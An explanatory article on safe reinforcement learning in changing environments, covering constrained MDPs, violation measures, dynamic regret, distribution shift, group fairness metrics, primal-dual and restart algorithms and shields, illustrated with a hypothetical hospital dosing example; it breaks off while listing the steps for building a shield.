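# Learning under safety constraints in changing environments, and how fairness requirements interact with robustness and uncertainty

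## What do safety limits, changing environments and fairness mean for a learning system?

Safe learning is the study of systems that improve their decisions through experience while keeping some harm, such as collisions or side effects, below a stated limit. This is harder when the environment changes during learning, because old evidence about what is safe becomes outdated. If the decisions concern people, the system may also have to treat different groups alike, according to a measure that someone has to choose.

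Suppose a hospital network uses software to guide treatment of a lung infection. Each week of a patient's stay, the software recommends either a standard or a strong dose of the same drug. The strong dose cures more patients but causes serious reactions in more of them. Patients belong to two groups, A and B, such as city residents and people from the surrounding countryside. Over time, the bacterium mutates, the population ages, and doctors change which patients they refer. All figures for this hospital are hypothetical.

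### The decision process and its cost limit

The usual model for step-by-step choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the patient's condition at the start of a week), a set of actions (the two doses), a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a), here the chance of recovery. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. One patient's stay of n weeks makes up an episode, and the value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over an episode:

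R(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Some versions have no final week. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses an infinite sum and multiplies the reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, with γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a), here the chance of a serious reaction, and a limit d. Write C(π) for the expected total cost, built from c exactly as R(π) is built from r. The problem is then:

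maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. A constraint limits reactions regardless of the number of recoveries. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each reaction from the reward would be simpler, but enough recoveries could then offset any number of reactions.

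Suppose each patient needs only one decision, between a strong dose and a standard dose. The strong dose cures 80 per cent of patients and causes a serious reaction in 15 per cent; the standard dose cures 60 per cent and causes a serious reaction in 5 per cent. Serious reactions are limited to 10 per cent. Giving everyone the strong dose breaks the limit, and giving everyone the standard dose uses only half of it. The best allowed policy tosses a fair coin for each patient, which cures 70 per cent and causes reactions in exactly 10 per cent. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, which an ordinary MDP never requires. The feasibility margin is the largest gap that any policy can leave below the limit, which here is the 5 percentage points left by the standard dose. Slater's condition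 requires this margin to be above zero.

### Four strengths of safety constraint

At the start, the software has no reliable figures for P, r or c and must estimate them from the patients it treats. This makes some violations hard to avoid. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that, without further assumptions, a learner can find out that an action is unsafe only by trying it at least once. The way violations are counted therefore matters a great deal.

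The mildest constraint limits the **expected total cost** of a single policy, C(π) ≤ d. It averages over patients and over the weeks of each stay. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways to write a safety constraint and count this among the most popular, partly because cost and reward have the same mathematical form, so the same algorithms can handle both.

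But a learner keeps changing its policy. Let πₖ be the policy in period k. The **cumulative violation** is the sum of C(πₖ) − d over all periods, so periods under the limit can offset periods over it. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, justify this measure with the examples of supply chains and energy systems, where a policy is safe as long as supply and demand balance in the long run. The argument is weaker for a hospital, because having few reactions in spring doesn't help the patients who had reactions in winter.

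The **positive violation** is the sum of max(0, C(πₖ) − d), so every breach adds to the total and slack never offsets a breach. Efroni and colleagues describe the difference from the signed sum as one of "error cancellations". Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* that, with the signed sum, a learner can make up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later.

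Four quarters at the hospital, with 100 patients each and a limit of 10 expected reactions per quarter, show how far the two measures can part:

| Quarter | Expected reactions | Difference from limit | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Year | 40 | 0 | 7 |

The year passes a test based on cumulative violation, which is zero, but its positive violation of 7 fails any test that allows no breach. Theoretical work usually requires only that the sum be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of periods, so the average breach shrinks towards zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* points out that the number of periods with a breach of at least ε cannot exceed the positive violation divided by ε, whereas a cumulative violation of zero gives no such bound. In the table, a positive violation of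 7 means that at most two quarters could have been 3 or more over the limit, and two were.

The strictest of the four is a **limit at every step**: c(s, a) ≤ τ for each single recommendation. The 6 expected reactions in the second quarter, the best of the year, might come from 90 patients with a risk of 2 per cent each and 10 patients with weak kidneys, to whom the software gave the strong dose at a risk of 42 per cent each. The quarterly average doesn't show those ten high risks. With τ at 10 per cent, each of the ten recommendations exceeds the limit by 32 percentage points. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) adds up such excesses over all steps without letting steps below the limit offset them, which gives a total of 3.2 expected reactions here. The paper defines an action as safe only if c(s, a) is within the limit and every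 state the action can lead to still offers a safe action. A dose that carries little risk this week is therefore unsafe if it may leave the patient in a condition where both doses are too dangerous next week.

Wachi and colleagues also list a milder per-step rule, which averages the cost over everyone in the same week of treatment. That average would also hide the ten patients, so "at every step" has to mean at every state the policy reaches.

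A safety limit that applies at every moment can be stricter than necessary. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a short burst of high energy use as long as it doesn't drain the battery. They instead require the policy used in each episode to satisfy an expected-cost constraint. Higher expected energy use at one point in a flight can then be offset by lower expected use elsewhere in that flight, but not by lower use in another flight. Where a step-by-step limit is appropriate, engineers can enforce it with a shield, a layer that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break the limit.

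### How the environment changes

An environment is non-stationary if its dynamics, rewards, costs or data distribution change over time. In a non-stationary CMDP, each episode has its own dynamics P, rewards r and costs c, and perhaps its own limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) illustrates a changing limit with a self-driving car. A speed cap of 40 miles per hour that suits the test track may be dangerously low on a highway and far too high off the road.

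Gradual drift is the mildest kind of change, and the variation budget measures it. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) introduced the idea. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, applied it to the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with no states in between. If μₜ(k) is the average reward of option k at time t, the environment may change in any way that satisfies:

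Σₜ maxₖ | μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k) | ≤ V

The left side adds up the largest change in any option's average reward at each step, and V is the budget. If the cure rate of the strong dose falls from 80 to 60 per cent while that of the standard dose stays the same, the fall uses 0.20 of the budget, whether it happens in ten steps of 2 points or one drop of 20. A fall to 60 followed by a return to 80 uses 0.40, although the rate ends where it began. For MDPs, the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the difference in rewards with a distance between successive decision processes that covers both rewards and transitions.

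Ding and Lavaei measure how much the best policy changes separately from how much the environment changes. Neither amount determines the other. If two drugs are almost equally good, a one-point change in one drug's cure rate can reverse the choice for every patient. But both cure rates can fall by 20 points without changing the choice.

Change may also come in abrupt switches with stable stretches between them, as when a new strain reaches the region within a week. A variation budget can describe this case too, which *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives as the budget's main advantage, but counting the switches is often more natural. It also matters whether the learner is told when a switch has happened. Coursey and colleagues assume that the boundaries are known, while Tomashevskiy treats the number, length and order of the stable stretches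 as unknown in advance.

The harshest assumption is that an adversary chooses the changes. Stradi and colleagues distinguish a stochastic setting, where the costs in each episode are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, from an adversarial setting, where the costs can be anything and the adversary may choose them based on the learner's past actions. The adversarial model is sensible for the hospital even if no one intends harm, because the environment may react to the policy. If heavy use of one drug breeds resistance to it, for example, an adversary is the worst-case version of that reaction. Besbes and colleagues present the variation budget as a limit on the adversary's power, since without one the rewards could be the most damaging possible at every moment.

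### Regret and dynamic regret

Regret is the reward that a learner loses compared with some benchmark policy. The classical benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight. With a safety constraint, it is the best fixed policy that respects the limit:

regret = Σₖ [ R(π\*) − R(πₖ) ]

This benchmark can be too easy in a changing environment. Suppose, ignoring the limit, that the strong dose cures 80 per cent of the first 100 patients and, after a mutation, 50 per cent of the next 100, while the standard dose cures 60 per cent throughout. Always giving the strong dose yields 130 expected recoveries, and always giving the standard dose yields 120. A learner that always gives the strong dose therefore has zero regret, although it gave the worse treatment to half its patients.

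Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best allowed policy for each period in turn:

dynamic regret = Σₖ [ Rₖ(πₖ\*) − Rₖ(πₖ) ]

Here Rₖ is the value under the conditions of period k. Switching doses at the right moment would have led to 140 recoveries, so the dynamic regret is 10. If the pattern repeats, the dynamic regret grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the ordinary regret stays at zero.

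Regret alone is also a poor guide when a learner can break its limit. In the earlier example, the best allowed policy cures 70 per cent of patients. A learner that gives everyone the strong dose cures 80 per cent, so its regret is −10 points per patient, but it exceeds the limit on reactions by 5 points. Because of this effect, which Efroni and colleagues note, work on CMDPs reports both regret and violation.

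### Shifts in the data behind a prediction

Part of the hospital's software only predicts. It uses features x (age, fever, blood values) to estimate an outcome y, such as whether the patient has the infection. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution p(x, y) when the software is in use differs from the one that produced the training data. The consequences depend greatly on which part of the distribution has changed.

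Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose that complications develop in 5 per cent of patients under 70 and in 20 per cent of older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall complication rate rises from 8 to 11 per cent, but the right prediction for each patient does not change.

Under **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak might raise the infected share of arrivals from 10 to 30 per cent, while fever still affects 80 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of the others. The chance that a feverish patient is infected then rises from 31 to 63 per cent. The right prediction for a given patient changes, but it can be calculated with Bayes' rule from the new infection rate and the unchanged fever rates.

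**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x). For example, a new strain may cause complications in 40 per cent of older patients where the old one caused them in 20 per cent. Patients with the same features now have a different risk, which a hospital cannot detect from unlabelled data, however much it collects. Tomashevskiy adds a category for cases in which p(x) and p(y | x) both change, which is probably what a hospital should expect. Tomashevskiy also applies the scheme to MDPs by treating the state as the input and the transition probability as the target.

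### Fairness between groups

A group fairness gap is the difference between groups in some chosen measure, and the choice decides a good deal. Let the software recommend the strong dose as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Need the strong dose | 50 | 20 |
| Need it and get it | 40 | 16 |
| Do not need it and get it | 10 | 8 |

**Demographic parity** requires the same rate of recommendation in each group, regardless of need. Group A gets the strong dose in 50 cases out of 100 and group B in 24, a gap of 26 points. Raising group B to 50 would close the gap, but at least 30 of those 50 patients would get a dose they do not need.

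**Equal opportunity** requires the same rate in both groups among those who need the treatment. The rate is 80 per cent in each (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B), so the gap is zero.

**Equalized odds** requires this and also the same rate among those who do not need the treatment. That rate is 20 per cent in group A (10 of 50) and 10 per cent in group B (8 of 80), so patients who do not need the strong dose are twice as likely to receive it if they are in group A.

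**Worst-group loss** is the average loss in the group where that average is highest. Suppose each wrong recommendation counts as a loss of 1. Group A has 10 missed and 10 needless doses among 100 patients, an error rate of 20 per cent, and group B has 4 missed and 8 needless doses among 100, or 12 per cent. The worst-group loss is 20 per cent, while the average over all patients is 16 per cent. Making the software worse for group B can narrow the gap between the groups, but it cannot reduce the worst-group loss.

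Safety costs can also differ between groups. If group A has 5 reactions per 100 patients and group B has 15, the hospital exactly meets an average limit of 10, even though group B is far over it. One remedy is to give each group its own cost and limit within the CMDP. Efroni and colleagues remark that some fairness constraints fit the CMDP framework in this way.

### Robust and uncertainty-aware learning

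A hospital that does not know the true reaction rate can prepare for its ignorance in two ways. **Robust learning** trains for the worst case in a stated set U of perturbations, distributions or models. For a predictor with parameters θ and loss ℓ:

minimise over θ the largest value of E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] over all distributions in U

If U contains only the distributions of groups A and B, the quantity to minimise is the worst-group loss. For dosing, U might contain every reaction rate for the strong dose between 5 and 15 per cent. The robust policy is designed for a rate of 15 per cent, however many patients the hospital has treated.

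**Uncertainty-aware learning** estimates how uncertain the system is and acts on that estimate. After 8 reactions in 100 patients, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 3 to 13 per cent; after 80 in 1,000, it runs from about 6.3 to 9.7 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, a cautious learner would withhold the strong dose after 100 patients but allow it after 1,000. Kitamura and colleagues apply this principle in their algorithm, which uses an optimistic estimate of the reward to encourage exploration and a pessimistic estimate for the constraint. The two approaches overlap, since a pessimistic estimate is itself a worst case over a set, but they differ in whether the set shrinks as data come in. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, observes that both kinds of method typically assume a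 safety model or uncertainty set that stays valid over time.

The width of the interval reflects **epistemic uncertainty**, which more data would remove. Even if the hospital knew that the rate was exactly 8 per cent, it could not tell which 8 patients in 100 would react. This **aleatoric uncertainty** would remain however much data the hospital collected on the same features, but a new blood test that detects susceptible patients would let the software learn to predict some of the reactions that had seemed random. After a mutation, the thousand earlier patients belong to an environment that no longer exists. An interval computed from them is as narrow as before, but its coverage, the share of cases in which such intervals contain the true outcome, may have fallen sharply.

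## Can a learner meet average safety limits when the environment changes?

A learner can keep its average cost close to a limit in a changing environment, as long as some safe policy is always available. It may have to give up a lot of reward to do so, and how much depends on the benchmark. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved that there is a natural benchmark no learner can achieve. *Online Learning with Constraints* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis) had announced this result earlier.

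### The impossibility result

The proof uses a repeated game without states. In each round, the learner picks a row and the environment, which Mannor and colleagues call Nature, picks a column. In the hospital example, the rows are doses and the columns are easy and hard weeks. The first number in each cell is the reward, and the second is the cost minus the limit, so a positive second number means a breach.

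| | Easy week | Hard week |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dose | 1, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Standard dose | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The strong dose always yields more reward. It exceeds the limit in hard weeks and falls below it by the same amount in easy weeks. The standard dose stays within the limit every week.

The benchmark is the best fixed mix of the two doses for someone who knows in advance what share q of the weeks will be hard. The mix must meet the limit only on average over the whole period, so it may exceed it in any single week. If the strong dose is used with probability p, the average reward is p − (1 − p)q and the average cost minus the limit is 2pq − 1. When at most half the weeks are hard, the best mix always uses the strong dose, for a reward of 1 per week. When more of them are hard, p can be at most 1/(2q), and the best average reward drops to 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q, which is 0 if every week is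 hard.

Nature can keep any learner from matching this benchmark with a simple strategy:

1. Choose hard weeks until the strong dose makes up at most three quarters of all doses so far.
2. Choose easy weeks for just as long, then return to step 1.

If the learner keeps the share of strong doses above three quarters, step 1 never ends, nearly all weeks are hard, and the average cost ends up at least 1/2 above the limit. A learner that respects the limit must therefore let the share fall, and Nature moves on to step 2. By the end of step 2, half of all weeks have been hard, so the benchmark would have earned 1 per week. But when the hard weeks stopped, at least half of the time had passed, and at least a quarter of the learner's doses so far had been standard. Even if the learner gives only strong doses in the easy weeks that follow, at least an eighth of all its doses are standard, and its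 average reward is at most 7/8. The same shortfall recurs at the end of every cycle, so regret grows in proportion to time.

Average safety limits are difficult to meet because, during a run of hard weeks, the learner cannot determine whether enough easy weeks will follow to offset its breaches.

The result needs costs that change. If Nature can influence only the rewards, Mannor and colleagues show that a learner can match the benchmark. It also needs a benchmark that may breach the limit in hard weeks. Much of the later work uses benchmarks without this freedom, which earn far less in the same game:

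| Benchmark | When it must meet the limit | Reward per week if half the weeks are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed mix | On average over the period | 1 |
| Best allowed mix for each week in turn | Every week | 0.5 |
| One fixed mix | Every week | 0.25 |

To meet the limit within a hard week, a policy can give the strong dose at most half the time, which earns 0 on average. In an easy week it can give the strong dose every time and earn 1, or 0.5 if it has to use the same even mix as in hard weeks. Dynamic regret uses the benchmark in the second row, which is always at least as hard to match as a fixed policy when there is no safety limit, but can be easier when there is one.

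No learner can guarantee a reward above 0.5 here either. Mannor and colleagues prove that a learner can always attain the convex hull of the benchmark's reward, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above that reward as q varies. In this game the hull is the straight line 1 − q. With a single constraint, no continuous function above the hull is attainable. In their strategy, the learner forecasts Nature's next move and chooses the best mix that would meet the limit if the forecast were right. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the weeks with a 30 per cent forecast of being hard turn out hard. Mannor and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for this, so they also tried simpler rules on a controller that puts a computer's processor to sleep to save power. One rule doubles a penalty weight whenever the average cost is over the limit and halves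 it otherwise.

### Primal-dual learning

Primal-dual methods for CMDPs also adjust a penalty weight, in smaller steps. They start from the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost in one number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The dual variable λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP problem. If λ is too low, the resulting policy breaches the limit, and if λ is too high, the policy wastes reward. A primal-dual method looks for the right policy and the right λ together. After each episode it makes two updates:

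new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) × exp( α [ Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a) ] )

λ ← max(0, λ + η (cost − d))

Q_r(s, a) and Q_c(s, a) are the learner's estimates of the total reward and cost over the rest of the episode if it takes action a in state s. The first update makes an action more likely if its estimated reward minus λ times its estimated cost is high. The second raises λ after an episode whose cost exceeds the limit and lowers it after an episode whose cost is below the limit. The step sizes are α and η.

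Suppose the hospital's limit d is 0.2 serious reactions per patient's stay, and η is 0.1. The strong dose causes exactly 0.2 reactions per stay, so λ remains at 0.3. The standard dose causes 0.1 and has a cure rate 36 percentage points lower. A mutation then raises the strong dose's rate to 0.5 reactions per stay. Compared with the standard dose, it now adds 0.4 reactions and 0.36 recoveries per stay, so it still has the higher Lagrangian value until λ reaches 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9. Each stay raises λ by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03, so λ takes 20 stays to rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Over those stays, patients have 10 expected reactions, 6 more than the limit allows.

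As long as λ stays above zero, the accumulated excess equals the change in λ divided by η, here 0.6 / 0.1. Doubling η would halve both the delay and the excess, but it would also make λ fluctuate more with random variation in the measured cost.

The learner keeps switching between doses after λ passes 0.9. Each standard dose leaves slack of 0.1 and lowers λ by 0.01, until the learner chooses the strong dose again, which raises λ by 0.03. In the long run, about one patient in four receives the strong dose, and the average is exactly 0.2 reactions per patient. The cumulative violation stays near 6, but each strong dose adds 0.3 to the positive violation, which therefore grows for as long as the learner runs.

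The example also makes the method look better than it is, because it lets the policy switch as soon as λ permits. With the exponential update, advantages accumulated before the mutation delay the switch. If each stay is a single decision, α is 0.1, and the learner started from even odds 300 stays before the mutation, then the strong dose's advantage of 0.33 per stay has raised the odds in its favour to about 20,000 to 1 by the time of the mutation. The odds return to even only about 150 episodes later, when the excess is more than 40 units.

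### Restarts and the feasibility margin

Periodic restarts limit this inertia. The algorithm of Ding and Lavaei resets the policy to equal probabilities at fixed intervals but keeps λ. On a separate schedule, it discards old data from its estimates of reward and cost. Restarting too often throws away useful experience, but the policy becomes outdated if restarts are too rare. In one version for finite sets of states and actions, the policy restarts every (K/B)^(2/3) episodes, where K is the number of episodes and B is the total change in the environment and in the best policy. With 10,000 episodes, the policy restarts every 100 episodes if B is 10 and every 25 if B is 80.

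The learner has to know B, or an upper bound on it, in advance. It also needs one of two further assumptions. The first is Slater's condition for every episode, with a known feasibility margin ρ. This margin caps the value that λ needs. At the right λ no policy has a higher Lagrangian value than the optimal policy π\*, whose value is R(π\*). If π₀ is a policy that leaves a margin of at least ρ, then R(π₀) + λρ ≤ R(π\*), and

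λ ≤ [ R(π\*) − R(π₀) ] / ρ ≤ H/ρ

if an episode has H steps and each earns between 0 and 1. Ding and Lavaei use this to hold λ below 2H/ρ.

A small margin makes learning slow. In the hospital example, the standard dose leaves a margin of 0.1. Suppose instead that the standard dose causes 0.19 reactions per stay, a margin of 0.01, and that the mutation raises the strong dose's rate from 0.2 to only 0.21. The strong dose loses its advantage at λ = 0.36 / 0.02 = 18. λ takes 17,700 episodes to rise from 0.3 to 18, and the excess is 177 units.

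The alternative assumption allows a margin of zero. The limit must still be attainable in every episode, and the learner must know how much costs and transitions will change between restarts. Ding and Lavaei suggest this assumption for cases where forecasts are available, such as forecasts of energy demand. Because the λ that the learner may need is no longer bounded, each dual update also subtracts a small multiple of λ to keep it from growing too large.

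Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, take a different approach that does not estimate transition probabilities at all. Their algorithm, Non-stationary Triple-Q, keeps one table of expected rewards, one of expected costs, and a running total of past violation that takes the place of λ. It divides the K episodes into frames of K^(3/5)/B^(2/3) episodes, resets both tables at the end of each frame, and updates the running total only then. (Both papers state the limit as a floor under a benefit, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.)

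Non-stationary Triple-Q uses a limit slightly stricter than the real one. The extra slack eventually offsets the early violations, so the cumulative violation is zero once K is large enough. This works only if Slater's condition guarantees that some policy can meet the stricter limit. The proof also assumes that no frame contains more than an even share of the total change, which fits steady drift better than a sudden change.

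When the budget B is unknown, a bandit algorithm chooses a guess for it from a list and runs Non-stationary Triple-Q with that guess for K^(5/9) episodes. It then uses the result to update the probability of choosing that guess again. If guesses were scored on reward alone, the bandit algorithm might favour ones that lead to breaches of the safety limit. Wei and colleagues therefore credit a guess with its reward only if the run met the limit. Whether or not it did, they add a small credit that shrinks as cost rises, so that a small breach scores better than a large one.

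For finite sets of states and actions, the bounds grow with K as follows. Each one except zero also contains a factor B^(1/3).

| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Dynamic regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, with a margin | B and ρ | K^(2/3) | K^(2/3) |
| Ding and Lavaei, with forecasts | B and the change between restarts | K^(2/3) to K^(3/4) | K^(5/6) to K^(3/4) |
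| Wei and colleagues, known budget | B | K^(4/5) | 0 for large K |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | ρ | K^(8/9) | 0 for large K |

In the second row, a tuning parameter trades regret against violation. The rates are K^(2/3) for regret and K^(5/6) for violation at one end of its range, and K^(3/4) for both at the other.

All four violation bounds allow offsetting. Ding and Lavaei sum the signed differences from the limit and only then replace a negative total with zero, while Wei and colleagues take the expected value of the signed sum.

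The bounds are consistent with the impossibility result because their benchmark must meet the limit in every episode and would earn only 0.5 in Nature's game. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to K, so K^(2/3) B^(1/3) grows as fast as K and the bounds become uninformative.

Wei and colleagues tested their known-budget algorithm in a simulated grid world that changes over time. The algorithm met the limit, but two earlier ones did not. One was designed for changing environments without limits, and the other for limits in a fixed environment.

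### Ways round the impossibility

If an adversary sets the costs and the benchmark has to meet the limit only on average, something has to give. One option is to settle for a fraction of the optimal reward. Suppose some policy stays below the limit by at least ρ in every episode, whatever the adversary does, and no policy ever exceeds the limit by more than H. A learner could follow the best policy with probability ρ/(ρ + H) and the safe one otherwise. In every episode, the expected cost minus the limit would then be at most

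[ρ/(ρ + H)] × H − [H/(ρ + H)] × ρ = 0

An algorithm that never rules out this mixture can guarantee the fraction ρ/(ρ + H) of the optimal reward, minus a regret that grows more slowly than time. This guarantee is often weak. In the previous section's one-decision example, the margin ρ was 0.05 and H was 1, so the fraction is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent. The best allowed policy cured 70 per cent of patients, so the guarantee corresponds to a cure rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the standard dose alone.

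*Beyond Slater's Condition*, by Stradi and colleagues, presents an algorithm with this kind of guarantee for CMDPs with bandit feedback, where the learner sees rewards and costs only for the states and actions it visits. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, and the rewards may be adversarial. The algorithm has no dual variable. In each episode, it estimates which policies meet the limit and improves its policy within that set. If the observed violation grows beyond what chance would explain, it gives recent costs more weight in the estimate.

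The algorithm's guarantees over T episodes depend on how the costs arise. If they come from one fixed distribution, regret and positive violation both grow as √T, without Slater's condition. If an adversary chooses them, cumulative violation has a √T bound without Slater's condition, but positive violation does not. Regret is also of order √T in this case, but it is measured against a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward that any policy could earn without a limit. Here ρ is the safe policy's margin per step at the worst state and action it uses. If the margin is zero, the fraction is also zero, and the learner has a guarantee on violation but none on reward. An earlier primal-dual algorithm by some of the same researchers, also from 2025, had bounds of order √T/ρ², where the factor 1/ρ² is 400 for a margin of 0.05.

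A fixed fraction of the optimum is a bad deal when costs are nearly stable. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, prove bounds that worsen gradually with the amount C by which the costs depart from a fixed pattern. They study bandits instead of CMDPs. For one constraint, with gₜ as the list of every option's expected cost minus the limit in round t,

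C = min over g of Σₜ ‖gₜ − g‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all options.

A change that uses more of the variation budget can have a smaller C. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients, and the strong dose has a reaction risk of 0.1. A faulty batch that raises the risk to 0.2 for 20 patients uses 0.2 of the variation budget and gives C = 2. A mutation that permanently raises the risk to 0.2 after 500 patients uses only 0.1 of the budget but gives C = 50. Restarts suit the mutation, while an algorithm whose bound depends on C suits the faulty batch.

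The learner does not need to know C, and rewards may change arbitrarily without adding to it. The benchmark is the same as in the impossibility result, a fixed mix that meets the limit on average. The bounds depend on what the learner sees after each round, and they grow as follows:

| Feedback | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and costs of all options | √T + C | √T + C |
| Costs of all options, reward of the chosen one | √T + C | √T + C |
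| Reward and cost of the chosen option only | √T + C√T | √T + C |

All three rows assume that some mix of options stays strictly within the limit in every round, and the last row requires a single option that does. The first row fits the processor controller, which can work out after each interval how every sleep setting would have performed. A hospital belongs in the last row because doctors do not see how a patient would have reacted to the other dose. Without constants, the regret bound for 1,000 patients is about 95 with the faulty batch and above 1,600 with the mutation. The second bound is useless because at most 1,000 patients can recover. The factor √T may be unavoidable here. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, but they have not proved it.

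Other researchers keep the adversary and choose a weaker benchmark. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, proposed a "K-benchmark", which must keep to its budget more strictly than a policy that only has to meet it over the whole period. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, require the benchmark to meet an adversarial constraint in every round. In Nature's game, that benchmark is the policy worth 0.25. Regret against it grows roughly as √T, and so does positive violation. The result requires convex loss and constraint functions that are fully visible after each round, and at least one action that satisfies the constraint in every round. That action doesn't have to satisfy the constraint by any margin.

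Yu and colleagues prove similar rates for constraints drawn from one fixed distribution, though their violation measure then lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. The benchmark has to meet the limit only in expectation. Their primal-dual method subtracts an adaptive term from the dual variable in each round. Earlier analyses relied on slack in the constraint to bring the dual variable back down, so their violation bounds grew as 1/ρ when the slack ρ was small. The constraint can be a fairness requirement, for example in a recommendation system.

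### What the bounds mean in practice

The exponents show how fast a learner improves with experience. With B fixed, halving the average regret per episode takes 4 times as many episodes if total regret grows as √K, 8 times as many for K^(2/3), 32 for K^(4/5) and 512 for K^(8/9). The last two are the rates of Wei and colleagues with and without a known budget, so even a rough upper bound on how much the environment will change is useful. The margin by which the fallback policy stays below the limit matters about as much, because many of these guarantees weaken or disappear as it shrinks. An engineer should check this margin under the worst expected conditions before deployment.

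The constants in these bounds are large. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, Wei and colleagues' formula for the number of episodes K required for zero violation gives more than 10^50. The positive-violation bound in *Beyond Slater's Condition* is far better but still loose. With 10 states, 2 actions, one constraint and 95 per cent confidence, it takes about 3 million episodes to drop below the largest possible violation. Actual performance is probably much better. In simulations with fixed cost distributions, Stradi and colleagues found clearly less violation with their algorithm than with two earlier ones. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing designs, but not for estimating how many patients will be harmed.

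They also give little information about when the harm occurs. In the worked example, all 6 units of excess fall on the first 20 patients after the mutation. Tuning for the best long-run bound can make the transition worse. For 10,000 episodes, Ding and Lavaei set η to about 0.01 instead of 0.1. λ then takes 200 episodes to climb from 0.3 to 0.9, and the excess totals 60 units. Under bandit feedback, the algorithm in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints* first tries every option about √T times, including those that turn out to be unsafe.

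Even a bound on total positive violation can allow large breaches in individual rounds. A total of 100 over 10,000 rounds could mean an excess of 0.01 in every round or of 1 in each of 100 rounds. The total is also calculated from the expected cost of the learner's whole mix of actions. Stradi and colleagues explain that this is necessary because, if actual outcomes counted, even the optimal policy's violation would grow in proportion to time. A violation of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that patients like the ten with weak kidneys are protected, which requires a limit at every step.

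## How can a limit be enforced at every step?

A system that must stay within a limit at every step can't learn from breaches the way primal-dual methods do, so it needs some knowledge of what is safe before it starts. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

Suppose the hospital can now choose any dose in milligrams, and no patient may face a reaction risk above 10 per cent. Trials have shown that 10 mg carries a risk of at most 4 per cent, so this dose is the safe starting set. If each extra milligram adds at most 0.2 percentage points, 40 mg is also within the limit, although nobody has tried it. But if mutations can raise the risk of every dose by up to 1 percentage point a week, 40 mg may be unsafe next week, and 10 mg may be unsafe after more than six weeks without new data. Without a bound on how fast the risk can change,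 past trials could not show that any dose is still safe.

The software also needs a fallback, an action that stays safe when it can no longer vouch for any other.

### Shields

A shield turns such knowledge into a filter on actions. Alshiekh and colleagues construct it before learning begins:

1. Write the safety rule as a finite-state machine that registers any breach.
2. Describe the environment in the same form, listing what can happen after each action but not how likely it is.
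3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment may make the worst possible moves, and find all states from which the system can avoid a breach forever.
4. Allow exactly those actions that lead to such a state whatever the environment does.

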